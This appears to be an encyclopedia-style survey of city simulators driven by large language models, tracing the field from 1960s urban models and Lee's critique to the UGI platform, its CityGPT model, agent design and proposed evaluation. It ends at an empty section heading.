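# Large language models as the core of city simulators: what urban agent platforms promise and what they risk

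## City simulation before and after language models

A city simulator is a computer program that tracks the roads, places, people and time of day in a model city and computes what happens when the people act. Planners want simulators because they can rarely experiment on a real city. A transport authority cannot close a bridge for two years to learn which commuters will suffer, and a council cannot build a hospital on two sites and keep the better one. In a simulator, they can easily test both by editing the map, running the simulated days and counting the late arrivals.

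How useful a city simulation's results are depends mostly on the part of the program that determines what each simulated person does next. For some sixty years modellers wrote that part by hand, as equations or rules. Since 2023 several research groups have instead used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The program describes a person and a situation in words, and the model's reply determines what that person does. The groups hope that cities will test bus fares, taxes and evacuation plans on simulated residents before trying them on real ones. Planners had much the same hope in the 1960s, but the results were bad enough that most of them avoided large computer models for decades.

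### Basic terms

A *macrosimulation* works with totals. It might use an equation that ties the number of trips between two districts to their populations and the distance between them. A *microsimulation* works with individuals. It might hold a record for every household in the city and give each one a yearly chance of moving house or buying a car. An *agent-based model* also lets the individuals respond to one another, so that patterns appear which nobody wrote into the program. In the economist Thomas Schelling's classic urban example, households move away whenever too few of their neighbours resemble them, and a mixed city separates into segregated districts even though every household would have been content on a mixed street. Researchers use these terms loosely. *Urban Generative Intelligence (UGI)* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the Tsinghua University preprint that became the best-known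 blueprint for simulators built on language models, treats microsimulation and agent-based simulation as the same thing.

A *digital twin* is a model of one city that is kept up to date with incoming data. An example is a street map that shows current traffic from road sensors and that operators use to retime the signals. A twin may contain a simulator, but many mainly display and analyse current conditions.

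A *large language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, then trained further to follow instructions. If asked to describe a weekday for a night-shift nurse who lives at the end of a metro line, it will produce a plausible one, with sleep in the morning and shopping in the late afternoon, even though nobody wrote a rule about nurses. In older simulators an *agent* is any simulated individual, but in newer work the word usually means a language model running in a loop. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as perceiving, reasoning and acting, with a memory that carries over from one round to the next. An agent playing the nurse could learn that the metro has stopped and take the bus instead.

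### The large models of the 1960s and Lee's "Requiem"

According to *Models in planning* (Batty, 2001), planners began using the term "model" in the 1960s, largely because computers could by then handle large sets of data. *City and Regional Planning Software in Context* (Phelan, 2009), a master's thesis at the University of Texas, lists many major projects, including ones in Philadelphia, San Francisco and Boston.

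Ira Lowry's 1964 model of Pittsburgh illustrates how early city simulations worked. *The Revival of Urban Modeling* (Benenson, 2012) describes how Lowry divided the city into a basic sector, whose customers are mostly elsewhere, a retail sector that serves local people, and households. The modeller supplies the location of the basic jobs. The program places the workers' homes around those jobs, with fewer homes farther away, and then places shops near the homes. Shop staff need homes too, so the program repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing. The result is a map of where people and jobs end up, but it does not represent individual people. Some modellers checked their work against history. In Greensboro, North Carolina, a team started its model from the land use of 1948 and compared the median run with the city of 1960.

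By the end of the decade, Phelan writes, few of the models were producing meaningful results, and officials were losing patience. In May 1973 Douglass Lee published "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" in the planners' professional journal. He concluded that the models had met none of their goals, and that for every one of those goals planners could find either a cheaper method or a better goal. San Francisco, by his account, had put $500,000 into one model and then abandoned it because it cost too much to use. Lee listed seven faults, which he called sins:

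- Hypercomprehensiveness: one model tries to explain too much at once.
- Grossness: the model runs on coarse totals.
- Hungriness: it needs huge amounts of data.
- Wrongheadedness: its equations do not behave as its designers claim.
- Complicatedness: its own builders can no longer follow it.
- Mechanicalness: everything has to fit the narrow language of computation.
- Expensiveness: the data and the fitting cost too much.

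Benenson's version of the list replaces wrongheadedness with "tuningness", which remains the most relevant criticism on it. Modellers adjust the program until its output looks reasonable, so the reasonable output is not evidence that the model is right.

The models had problems besides accuracy. Phelan writes that the article appeared when planners were losing faith in expert solutions generally. Opponents had just defeated Robert Moses's expressway across lower Manhattan, and the authorities in St. Louis had begun to demolish the Pruitt-Igoe housing project. During the 1970s planners turned from the computer output they had read in the 1960s to meetings with residents, and it was not obvious what a large model could contribute to those meetings.

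A modest number of the models survived. Miller (2018), in *Integrated urban modeling*, cites a 2013 review that counted about 200 model systems built over forty years, of which perhaps 20 to 40 were in active use. Some regions had adopted models while others had dropped theirs, so use had barely grown, and Miller thought the field had stagnated. UrbanSim, a vendor, is more optimistic in *How Useful are Urban Models in 2022?* (2022), which reports that fourteen of the regional bodies that plan transport in the United States use the company's models. Researchers also continued to discuss Lee's critique. Te Brömmelstroet, Pelzer and Geertman (2014), in *Forty years after Lee's Requiem*, asked whether planners had got beyond Lee's seven sins, and Batty (2014), in *Can it Happen Again?*, connected the critique to the new enthusiasm for smart cities.

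### What rule-driven agents could not do

From the 1990s, modellers increasingly simulated individuals instead of totals, which at least made the models less coarse. The approach worked best for movement, and simulated cars and pedestrians can match real flows closely. Benenson argues that models work when the objects are physical, the data exist and the modeller understands the laws of the objects' behaviour. These conditions hold for one car following another, but not for a household deciding how to spend Saturday.

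The usual way around this was to give each agent a few simple rules, which left out most of the reasons behind people's trips. Xu and colleagues give the example of TimeGeo, an established generator of travel patterns, which moves people between home, work and "other" according to simplified statistics. Such an agent can make the right number of trips to "other", but the model doesn't distinguish a pharmacy from a cinema. If the pharmacy closes or a flu epidemic starts, the rules don't account for a pharmacy trip becoming urgent or a cinema trip becoming unwise. The modeller would have to foresee the event, write a new rule and find data to set its numbers.

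Newer platforms respond to the limits of hand-written rules. In *CitySim*, Bougie and Watanabe argue that these rules restrict the simulation of intentions, plans and adaptation, and *GATSim* (2025), a simulator of urban travel, makes the same point about the variety of travel decisions. Machine learning had already reduced the need for such rules somewhat. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, so developers do not have to specify its behaviour. They still have to choose the reward, though, and Han and colleagues add that such agents depend on a training environment built for one task and cope poorly with unexpected events.

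Rules remain useful alongside language models, and UGI itself simulates driving with conventional car-following formulas. Rules are also easy to understand. Han and colleagues credit the spread of rule-based systems in planning and traffic control to their transparency, and Miller reports that the simple, intuitive structure of an agent-based travel model helped win the confidence of senior city officials. *Inverting normative city theories and computational urban models* (2017) recounts a paradox identified by Batty, that the more decision-making detail modellers add, the harder the model is to validate and the less likely it is to replicate the real situation.

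Language models seem to ease some of the problems on Lee's list but not others. They ease grossness, since every resident can have a biography, and mechanicalness, since ordinary words can describe a situation that no variable covers. They probably make complicatedness worse, because nobody can tell from a language model's internal numbers why a simulated nurse took the bus. Modellers can also tune a simulation in a new way, by rewording the instructions until the residents look right. Hungriness remains a problem, as UGI draws on street maps, land-use and population data, travel records, company information, rents and satellite images. As for expense, Xu and colleagues themselves describe large societies of language-model agents as an unsolved computational problem.

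### The turn of 2023

In April 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University and Google published *Generative Agents*, which introduced Smallville, a simulated village of 25 residents. A language model generated what each resident did and said from a short written biography and a growing record of the resident's experiences. The researchers gave one resident the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the news spread by conversation to about half the village, and five guests turned up at the right place and time, although the simulation had no rules about parties. The researchers tested whether people found the residents believable, but did not compare Smallville, which was invented, with a real village.

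UGI followed on 20 December 2023 and simulated a real city instead of the village. Its makers connected a simulator and a store of facts about places to CityGPT, a language model they had trained further on city data. The language model is the *generative core*, meaning that its output determines what each agent does. A written profile, or *persona*, defines the character the model plays. The agents live in a *textual urban environment*, a simulated city that they perceive and act on only through written descriptions and commands. They are *embodied* in the limited sense that each has a location and its actions have consequences there, such as arriving late after driving into a traffic jam.

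Xu and colleagues build both *simulation agents* and *decision-making agents*. A simulation agent should behave as a resident would, including any bad habits, so that many such agents together reproduce a population. A decision-making agent should solve a task well, such as recommending a restaurant or scheduling a day's errands. Doing one job well is weak evidence that an agent can do the other, since real people often choose slower routes.

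The stated aims are broad. Simulated residents could stand in for travel surveys, which are slow, expensive and too infrequent to catch quick changes in behaviour. Firms could use the system to choose shop sites, economists could test policy changes, and governments could rehearse emergencies, for which real data are scarce. The general claim about policy is worded confidently: "policymakers can develop and evaluate policies in a simulated societal landscape".

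Other platforms soon joined it. The main ones are:

- Smallville (Stanford University and Google, 2023), an invented village of 25 residents.
- UGI (Tsinghua University, 2023), the blueprint for agents in a text version of a real city.
- OpenCity (Tsinghua University, 2024), a framework for very large numbers of agents, which Zeng, Yan and colleagues, in *Designing A Scalable LLM Agent Framework for Large-scale Urban Segregation Simulation*, present as a policy sandbox.
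- AgentSociety (Tsinghua University, 2025), a simulated society whose agents also have social and economic lives.
- CitySim (Woven by Toyota, 2025), a simulator whose agents draw up their own daily schedules.
- GATSim (a research group in China, 2025), a simulator of urban travel.

Three of the six come from one university, and some researchers worked on more than one of them, so similar findings about UGI and OpenCity are not fully independent.

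A peer-reviewed version of the UGI paper took more than two years to appear and was more cautious. The preprint's subtitle was "A Foundational Platform for Agents in Embodied City Environment". In March 2026, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the new version in *PLOS Complex Systems* as *Towards a foundational platform for generative agents in simulated city environment*, adding "Towards" and replacing "embodied" with "simulated".

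The abstracts changed in the same way. In 2023 the researchers proposed a platform with CityGPT at its centre, described it as addressing specific urban problems, called the work a "transformative step" and promised to release the code soon. In 2026 they first review the literature and then "conceptualize" the platform, and the abstract no longer mentions CityGPT or a code release. In 2023 they described the problem as a general gap between technology and practice, while in 2026 they attribute that gap to existing simulations, which represent human behaviour poorly. Some of the earlier confidence remains, as they also write in 2026 of unleashing the power of these agents.

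The humbler framing fits the preprint's contents better. Xu and colleagues proposed a three-level evaluation, from quiz questions to complete tasks in the city, but illustrated it with two sample questions and gave no success rates. They also conceded that it was unclear whether such agents could cope with a complex urban environment. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), including Batty, argue in *Generative AI in urban science and practice*, a review published in *Nature Cities* in August, that the value of such tools depends less on technical novelty than on honest evaluation and human accountability.

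### The case for testing policies in a simulator

Nobody at Tsinghua set the promise out as a formal argument, but the preprint contains all the pieces of one:

1. A language model carries usable knowledge of how people and cities behave.
2. A written description gives the model enough of the city to act in.
3. Many such agents together reproduce the patterns of a real city.
4. A simulator that matches the present can predict the effect of a policy.

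Therefore cities can test their policies in the simulator first.

Language models may contain usable knowledge of city life because people have written a great deal about how they live. Xu and colleagues credit the models with common sense and a feel for social norms, and nobody has to specify that schools empty in the afternoon. They also found that general-purpose models lacked enough specifically urban knowledge, so they trained their own. A more difficult concern is that writing about city life is not a representative sample of it. For example, office workers complain online about their commutes far more than night cleaners do.

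A written description may well be enough for some decisions but not for others in the same simulated city. An agent choosing a supermarket may need only a list of shops with distances and prices. But people walking home at midnight rely on details that few databases record, such as broken lights in an underpass.

Reproducing real patterns is the easiest of these claims to test, because cities have the data. Xu and colleagues give the daily number of commuters between two places as an example of what simulated agents should get right. Gaps in knowledge or description should lead to wrong numbers here, although two errors can cancel out. Smallville provides little support for this claim because it was tested for *face validity*, meaning whether it looks plausible to a human reader. Each agent can seem plausible even when twice as many of them go to the café as would in reality.

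Using a city simulator to guide policy depends mostly on the step from matching the present to predicting a policy's effect, and language models leave that step as it was in the 1960s. A forecast of what would happen under a policy that has not occurred is a *counterfactual prediction*. Suppose a simulator perfectly reproduces bus ridership in a city where the fare has been two dollars for ten years. Because the fare never changed, many different assumptions about how riders react to price would fit the data equally well, so the fit gives no support to a forecast for a three-dollar fare. Miller makes a related criticism of the models that cities already use: at best they capture a housing market as it stood when the modellers fitted them, and they do not model the process of change.

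Defenders of language models argue that agents built on them may react sensibly to a fare they have never faced, because the training text includes accounts of fare rises, strikes and free-travel schemes from all over the world. A formula fitted to one city's ridership contains only that city's past. This seems a real advantage, but perhaps smaller than it sounds, because common sense is a poor guide to the size of an effect. A council already expects a higher fare to lose riders, and it needs to know whether it will lose two per cent or twelve.

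The best evidence would come from the Greensboro team's method of starting the simulator at a date before a known change, running it forward and comparing the result with what happened. This test is less reliable with a language model, because its training text may already describe the outcome. Without such a test, a city can still use a simulator for a more modest purpose. According to Benenson, Jay Forrester, whose 1969 urban models were among the most ambitious, came to regard comprehensive models as tools for learning rather than prediction. A planning office might run a proposed bus cut through a simulated district to find objections it had overlooked, then ask the people who ride the bus.

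## How a city is turned into text that agents can read and act on

To test a bus cut in a simulated district, a planning office first needs the district in a form that a language model can use. The model takes in and produces text, so another program has to store the map, move people around on it, and translate between the simulation and text. Simulated residents can act only on what that program passes along and what the language model guesses. Xu and colleagues describe UGI's version of this program step by step, so a reader can check which parts of the simulated city come from measurement.

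### The map and the facts about places

UGI combines two pictures of a city. One is physical, with roads, junctions and *areas of interest* (AOIs), which are plots of land such as a housing estate, a factory or a park. The other concerns what people can do there, and consists of *points of interest* (POIs), which are mapped places that someone can visit, such as a restaurant or a repair shop. The database links each POI to the area around it, so an agent's wish to eat lunch can become a trip to a particular plot. The records are short:

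- A road has an identity number, a shape, a number of lanes and a speed limit.
- A junction has a list of the roads that meet there, the turns that drivers can make and the phases of the traffic signals.
- An area has a boundary, a type of land use, a population and the points where it joins the roads.
- A POI has a name, a category, coordinates and the number of its area.
- A person has a home and a list of trips, each with a start, a destination, a departure time and a mode such as walking or driving.

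The shapes of roads and areas come from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map whose completeness varies by place. Xu and colleagues merge redundant points and lines until each line stands for one real road. They then fill in missing details, using a road's class to set its number of lanes and speed limit, and a junction's geometry to classify it as a crossroads, a ramp or a T-junction. Land use and population come from separate research datasets. The team takes company names and sizes, average wages, average rents and typical spending from public websites and attaches them to the areas. The database also holds satellite pictures and street photographs taken every 100 metres.

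Other simulators divide the roads more finely. MOSS is a traffic simulator whose companion tool builds the maps for AgentSociety. According to MOSS's *Core Concepts*, the basic unit is the lane, which can be for driving, walking or rail transit, with no separate type for cycle paths.

Records like these don't show how places relate to one another, so UGI adds UrbanKG, a *knowledge graph*, which is a database of facts that each link two things by a named relation. Some relations are spatial, such as one area bordering another. Others concern business and habit, such as two shops belonging to the same brand, competing, or attracting the same visitors. An agent whose usual supermarket has closed could use the graph to find a similar one nearby.

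### The engine and its added layers

The engine, called Mirage, keeps the simulated clock and moves everyone. A language model may determine where a person goes and when, but standard formulas do the driving. For following the car ahead, UGI uses the intelligent driver model, which computes acceleration as

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v is its speed, v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s is the gap to the car in front and s\* is the gap the driver wants. When both cars travel at the same speed, s\* is a minimum distance plus a time margin multiplied by the speed. With a minimum of 2 metres and a margin of 1.5 seconds, a driver at 10 metres per second wants a gap of 17 metres. If that driver's preferred speed is 15 metres per second and the gap is 34 metres, the bracket comes to about 0.55 and the car speeds up. At a gap of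 17 metres, the bracket is about −0.2 and the car brakes gently.

A second formula, MOBIL, handles lane changes. A driver changes lanes if the gain in acceleration is greater than the braking it forces on others, multiplied by a politeness factor. A published pedestrian model handles walking. Xu and colleagues report that the engine runs a city of nearly a million people more than ten times faster than real time. Using a language model to decide for each person would take far longer.

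UGI adds several layers to its simulation of movement. One carries messages, which a person can send to chosen people or broadcast to anyone nearby. Another transfers money, mainly when someone visits a POI. The simulator records spending, income or tax depending on the type of place, and adds interest at regular intervals. UGI can also connect to PYPOWER, an existing program that calculates flows in a power grid. Two other programs cover water supply and drainage, and a digital twin of a mobile network covers communications.

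*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) organises a similar environment into linked urban, social and economic spaces. Its online documentation now presents the version 1 city framework as suitable mainly for maintaining older projects, so studies built on that framework describe software that its developers no longer focus on.

### Asking questions and giving orders

A program can sense UGI's city through three main calls. GetAoi takes an area's ID number and returns the people in it and the number of recent arrivals and departures. GetRoad returns the vehicles and pedestrians on a road, their average speed and the congestion level. GetPerson returns someone's position, speed, direction and current trip.

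The only control call, SetTrips, replaces a person's list of trips. By rewriting the list, an agent can leave earlier, stay longer, take the bus or go somewhere else. Having one call makes the system simple to program but limits an agent's physical actions. An agent can go to the market, but it can't choose to slow down to look in a window or cross the road to avoid someone.

Thousands of agents repeatedly checking for changes would overload the simulator. A program can instead sign up to receive a message when someone enters or leaves a given area or road, or when a given person starts or finishes a trip. A simulated shopkeeper could wait for a customer this way.

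For language models and users who don't write code, the team wraps these functions in standard English phrases. Suppose agent 1000 is an office worker planning errands, and its program sends "Get AOI with ID 500000000". The one-sentence reply gives an area of 26,059 square metres (between three and four football pitches), a population of 1,219, commercial land use, 51 POIs and connections to roads 10, 11 and 23. It doesn't name the POIs, so an agent looking for a pharmacy has to look them up separately.

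The program adds the sentence, the persona and the time of day to the language model's instructions, and the model replies with an order. In the preprint's sample order, agent 1000 is to drive to area 500000001 at 09:20 and walk to area 500000010 at 11:00. The wrapper turns this into a new list of two trips and answers "OK", which means only that the simulator has accepted the list. When the simulated clock reaches 09:20, the engine puts a car on the road and moves it according to the formulas. If a queue has formed, the agent arrives late, but it finds out only if its program checks the road or the car's position, or has asked for a message at the end of the trip.

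Errors can also occur when the software turns a model's order into a place on the map. *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (Santos, Viana and Silva, 2026) examined how AgentSociety chooses destinations and found that it could pick from every place on the map when an agent was hungry, so the agent might end up somewhere distant that had nothing to do with food. The software did not record which places agents visited, so a user who read only the agents' sensible plans would have missed the error.

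*GenWorld* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter interface for a simulation of Higashihiroshima, Japan. Its program sorts each resident's situation into coarse categories and offers a fixed list of possible actions. It checks the format of the model's reply, substitutes a standard action if the format is wrong, and logs every step so that an auditor can trace a strange trip to its cause. However, residents can only do what is on the list, which brings back some of the rigidity of hand-written rules.

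### What "embodied" means

An *embodied urban agent* must have a location where its actions have consequences, and it must perceive those consequences, though not necessarily by sight. A chatbot that recommends restaurants in Beijing doesn't qualify because it has no location there. An agent that orders a drive, receives "OK" and never learns that it arrived late doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't perceive the result of its action.

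UGI's agents can meet this definition, but their location constrains them less than it would a person. The sensing calls accept the ID number of any area or road, so an agent at home could count the people in a market across the city, which a real resident could not do without a very good phone app. An agent's location affects how long its trips take but not what it can know. A modeller who wants agents to know only what real residents would know has to add that limit.

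*MobileCity* (Ye, Bougie and colleagues, 2025) places its agents on a tile map of an invented city with 18 buildings, including eight apartment blocks and two offices. Time advances in steps of 15 seconds. Agents can walk, ride a small personal vehicle or take a bus, and each route has a travel time and a price. Rain makes the personal vehicle less attractive. Agents that meet in the same place can talk. Their levels of fullness, energy, health and happiness change during the day, which brings them closer to having a body than UGI's position and speed do. However, a language model wrote the venue descriptions from the buildings' names, so a café offers whatever the model associates with the word "café". The model also wrote the list of possible actions before the simulation started.

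A third approach starts from photographs. *Generative agents in the streets* (Verma, Mumm and Carlow, 2023) used Google Street View images of Amsterdam. Its language model could not process images, so vision programs measured features of each one, such as the share covered by trees and the number of cars, and a second language model turned the measurements into a description. Agents moved from one decision point to the next, which the researchers compare to walking with closed eyes and opening them only at junctions. Ten agents with different personalities looked for a restaurant in a grid of 16 scenes and later rated the scenes for safety and liveliness. They mostly avoided alleys and empty streets and gave them lower ratings. People might well do the same, but the researchers could not judge whether a particular rating was justified.

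*EmbodiedCity* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses "embodied" as roboticists do, for an agent that observes from a first-person perspective in real time, acts and receives feedback. The team built a three-dimensional model of a Beijing business district measuring 2.8 by 2.4 kilometres, including about 200 buildings modelled by hand from street photographs. Mirage, the engine behind UGI, moves the background traffic and pedestrians. The agents are drones and driverless vehicles with cameras, distance sensors and satellite positioning. They make decisions but do not represent residents.

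Some facts about a city are also harder to obtain by sight than from text. Gao and colleagues asked models questions such as how many crosswalks were visible in a full turn. The best model in the 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo, scored about 13 out of 100 on counting and 77 on distance. The scores measured how many words its answers shared with the correct ones. Newer models are much stronger, but UGI's agents don't need to count by sight because they are given the count of 51 places.

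*TravelAgent* (Noyman, Hu and Larson, 2024) is meant for designers who want to know whether people could find their way through an unbuilt place. The designer supplies a simple three-dimensional model, and an image generator turns it into realistic eye-level pictures. The program also measures distances to nearby objects and gives them to the agent as text, such as a wall two metres ahead. The researchers added a map marking where the agent has already been because early agents kept returning to the same spots. They had first tried Street View, but its camera sits in the middle of the road and its photographs cannot show a new design or different weather.

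In the main experiment agents had to walk to a subway station, and 76 of 100 runs succeeded. The journal version (Noyman, Hu and Larson, 2026) gives a rate of about 80 per cent over 200 simulations. These rates are hard to interpret as tests of wayfinding, because in the 2024 experiment the instructions were to go down the street, turn left and look for a large sign. The agents kept to the main road even though the scene contained shortcuts. They failed most often at night, which might help a designer think about lighting. But the generator probably invented much of the brick and glass that agents mentioned, and Noyman and colleagues note that the images are not consistent from one step to the next.

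| System | Where the agent is | What it perceives that the others do not | What it has no access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGI | An area or road in a text copy of a real city | Exact headcounts and congestion for any part of the city | The look of a street |
| MobileCity | A tile in an invented city | Its own hunger and tiredness, and the price of a ride | Any real place |
| Agents in Amsterdam photographs | A junction | Photographs of real streets, summarised in words | Whatever lies between junctions |
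| EmbodiedCity | A point in a 3D copy of a Beijing district | Its own tilt and acceleration, and the view from the air | Needs, errands and a household |
| TravelAgent | A point in a designer's 3D scene | An unbuilt street in a chosen season and at a chosen hour | The materials a builder would really use |

Recent visual platforms are more realistic. In *360CityArena* (2026), agents move through photorealistic, changing street scenes. *UrbanGround* (2026) combines a first-person view of a full-scale city with an overhead map that marks the agent's position, and it pauses the city while the model generates its reply. The pause makes comparisons between fast and slow models fair, but it also means that an agent never misses a green light by responding too slowly.

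Simulators that give agents richer perception than text have so far been smaller. EmbodiedCity's online platform accepts eight agents at a time, while UGI's engine is built for whole cities. A transport authority that wants to simulate everyone's commute therefore has little choice but to use text, while an architect testing one station entrance can use images.

### Whether a written description is enough

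The case for testing policies in a simulator assumes that a written description tells the model enough about the city to act in it. Piao and colleagues question the realism and objectivity of text-based environments, mainly those in which a language model makes up the feedback. UGI's replies come from a simulator that keeps track of the city, so two agents who ask about road 10 at the same moment get the same answer. This consistency is an advantage, but the answer may still be wrong.

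The sentence about area 500000000 does not include how crowded the area is. The agent can make a second call to list everyone there, but the list does not show whether 200 people are queueing at one bakery or spread over 51 places. Prices are also missing. The database has average rents and typical spending by type of POI, but a resident could not learn from these that one canteen costs half as much as the others.

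UGI's road records omit slope, so a wheelchair user and a runner would appear to face the same street. Cities could fix this fairly easily, since many have elevation data, and Li and colleagues include elevation in their model of Higashihiroshima. Fear is harder to record. A language model could use UGI's street photographs to guess which streets feel unsafe after dark, but residents may feel differently. Verma and colleagues list what their photo descriptions missed, including paving, street width, signs that restrict access, and tram stops. They had started with more vision programs, but the extra detail left the agents unable to decide quickly.

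Informal places are the most serious omission because no extra call can recover them. An unlicensed food stall, a prayer room in a flat or a path through a courtyard has no number unless someone has mapped it, and a trip list can contain only numbered places. If a city simulated clearing a street market that was missing from its map, the simulation would not show anyone losing their livelihood.

UGI stores roughly what someone choosing a lunch place sees on a phone map, which is little more than names, types and distances. That seems realistic for simulating a first visit to an unfamiliar district. In their own neighbourhood, though, people rely on years of experience, such as knowing which underpass floods and which grocer gives credit. Unless the modeller writes that experience into the agent's memory, the language model has to fall back on what is typical of commercial districts in its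 training text. An agent might then avoid a market because markets are usually crowded, even if this one is nearly empty.

UGI's text may therefore be enough for testing a new express bus but not a ramp or a street lamp. A modeller can partly check this by adding a fact, such as the gradient of each street, and simulating the same day again. If many agents change their routes, the earlier description left out too much. If few do, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may underestimate how much real people avoid hills.

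Li and colleagues argue that a useful environment should offer more than a list of points of interest. They place 196,608 synthetic residents in individual buildings, with real schools and workplaces, and check the population against census tables and commuting distances against mobile-phone data. Even so, they describe their test cases as diagnostics of the software and leave calibrated forecasts of traffic or evacuation to future work.

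Some of the information UGI does give its agents is also estimated. Nobody can record every trip in a city, so Xu and colleagues use machine-learning models to generate trips for the whole population from samples such as check-ins and GPS tracks, which raise privacy questions. People who rarely check in and leave no GPS tracks are probably underrepresented in these samples. The team also has no map of the real power lines and water pipes, so it treats each area as a point, estimates demand from population and land use, and groups the points into a hierarchy of larger nodes. PYPOWER can accurately calculate how electricity flows through the resulting grid, but that grid may differ from the real one.

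The agent receives none of this history. A population of 1,219 appears in the same form whether someone counted the people or a formula estimated them. Suppose the invented grid connects a clinic to the wrong substation, and a planner simulates a failure at that substation. In the simulation, the clinic loses power, its patients travel to another clinic, and the roads there fill up. Each agent has behaved sensibly, but the traffic jam results from a wrong guess about the clinic's power supply. The wrapper could add the word "estimated" to such values. Language models might not give the label much weight, but the planner could at least trace the jam back to the guess.

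## The language model as the mind of an agent

After a program describes a city in text, a language model uses that description to choose a resident's actions. Xu and colleagues regard this as the critical step, writing that the language model's ability sets the upper limit of the whole system. The case for testing policies in a simulator also starts with the claim that a language model has usable knowledge of how people and cities behave.

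### What counts as a generative core

A language model is the generative core of a simulator if the simulated residents would have no way of choosing what to do without it. In UGI, for example, the engine can move a car to a market, but only the language model's reply determines whether anyone goes there.

Researchers also use language models for other urban jobs that look similar:

- A model can write data directly. A researcher asks for a table of 100 cities with their populations, and the model produces one. Nobody in the table travels or gets stuck in traffic, so no simulator stands between the model's guess and the result.
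- A chatbot can answer questions over city data. *UrbanDS* (2026) describes a system that receives a question and a large pool of datasets, finds the relevant ones and runs the analysis. Such a system might tell a planner how many people rode a bus line last March, but it doesn't play any of the passengers.
- A rule-based agent can have a language front end. Hand-written rules choose the trips, and the model only translates a user's typed request into a command or describes the trips in ordinary prose. Without it, the residents would travel exactly as before.

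When a language model generates the agents' behavior, its mistakes change what happens in the simulated city, whereas a mistake in a front end garbles a report. The effects can also spread, because one agent's needless car trip slows down everyone behind it.

### The agent loop

Xu and colleagues represent each agent's state of mind with three written components: its persona, a memory of what it has done and whom it has dealt with, and a short description of what it likes. Three other components let the agent perceive its surroundings, act by changing its trips or status, and communicate with other agents. A program combines the written components with the latest perceptions in a *prompt*, the text that the language model receives, and carries out the actions specified in the reply. The outcome goes into the agent's memory, and the cycle repeats.

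The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. An agent remembers a closed metro line only if the program copies that fact into the next prompt. Much of an agent's character therefore depends on how its designers select and store text. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Intelligence Systems in Urban Space* (2026), a survey, separates short-term memory, which holds the state of the current task, from long-term memory, which holds facts and reusable experience. *Cognitive Agents in Urban Mobility* describes a design in which memories fade with time but grow stronger with frequent use. Designers can also add other components. AgentSociety, for example, gives agents needs such as hunger, which prompt them to plan.

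According to *Cognitive Agents in Urban Mobility*, these designs differ from older simulations by simulating the reasoning behind a decision as well as the action. Written reasons make an odd trip easier to investigate. But the model generates those reasons too, so they may not match why real people in that position act, or even which part of the prompt led to the reply.

The same model usually plays every resident, so any difference between two neighbours comes from their personas, memories and surroundings, or from randomness in how the model picks its words.

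### One decision from prompt to action

UGI's agent for daily travel uses memory, persona, perception and action, and leaves out communication. Suppose it plays an invented pharmacist, aged 35, who has run out of milk:

1. Before the day begins, the program asks for a routine that fits her persona. The reply puts her at work from 09:00 to 17:30. Xu and colleagues call such fixed commitments anchor points.
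2. At 17:30 the program asks the simulator for the state of the roads around her and looks up nearby shops.
3. It writes a prompt containing her persona, her past trips, her anchor points, the time and the traffic. The prompt tells the model to choose her next activity without breaking an anchor point and to answer in a fixed format.
4. The model computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. If her record contains six visits to the same supermarket, that supermarket becomes a more probable answer.
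5. The program finds the supermarket's area number in the reply and rewrites her list of trips.
6. The engine walks her there. The program adds the visit to her memory, and it appears in the next prompt.

The anchor points keep her life coherent, since a model that chose every step afresh might send her to the cinema in the middle of a shift. They also make the evidence harder to interpret, because if a thousand such agents reproduce the morning rush hour, they do so partly because they were instructed to respect working hours.

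### How CityGPT learned about cities

Xu and colleagues built CityGPT by training Baichuan2-7B, an open Chinese model with about seven billion parameters, in two stages.

The first was *continued pre-training*, which resumes a model's original next-word training on new text. The team used research papers, code and web pages, along with three kinds of city data. For each fact in the UrbanKG knowledge graph, ChatGPT wrote a sentence, and the team trained on the fact and the sentence together. They left map objects unchanged, in a standard file format for geographic data, and turned each recorded session of a person's behaviour into one training text. This took about a week on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

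The team had considered alternatives. A system that looks facts up when it needs them can use only a few at a time, and training only on questions and answers can teach a model to make up facts it never learned.

The second stage taught the model to follow instructions. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on prompts paired with good replies. These pairs came from general chat collections, questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote about the urban texts, and worked solutions to tasks such as planning a schedule or finding a route. *Preference optimisation* trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. It makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. The pairs for this step came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of rated replies.

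Little of this training teaches the model to behave like a resident. The fine-tuning examples teach correct schedules and good routes, and the preference data favour replies that a chatbot user would like. Only the behaviour records in the first stage show what people did, including their detours and wasted time. CityGPT's training therefore suits a decision-making agent better than a simulation agent, although UGI uses the model for both.

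### Three levels of evaluation

Xu and colleagues proposed to test CityGPT and its agents at three levels:

- Level 1 tests urban knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Some come from existing collections, including one built on China's college entrance examination. ChatGPT writes the others from passages of CityGPT's training text, and a further prompt has ChatGPT discard the poor ones.
- Level 2 tests simple reasoning. Volunteers from various backgrounds write questions and answers that nobody could copy straight out of the training text.
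- Level 3 tests agents on whole tasks: predicting someone's next location, finding a place without a map, planning a day and simulating a society. Every model gets the same agent design and access to the same simulator, and the score is the success rate over hundreds of cases.

The levels get harder in a sensible order, and giving every model the same agent design shows how much the model itself contributes. Level 1 is flawed, though, because CityGPT was trained on the passages behind many of the questions, which gives it an advantage over any rival that was not.

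The preprint by Xu and colleagues presents only two Level 2 questions, one on common knowledge and one on route planning, and reports no scores. ChatGPT answers both incorrectly and CityGPT answers both correctly. Xu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT cannot solve such simple problems and that CityGPT solves them easily, but two examples that the developers chose cannot support a general comparison. The abstract of their 2026 journal version reports no scores either.

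### What later benchmarks found

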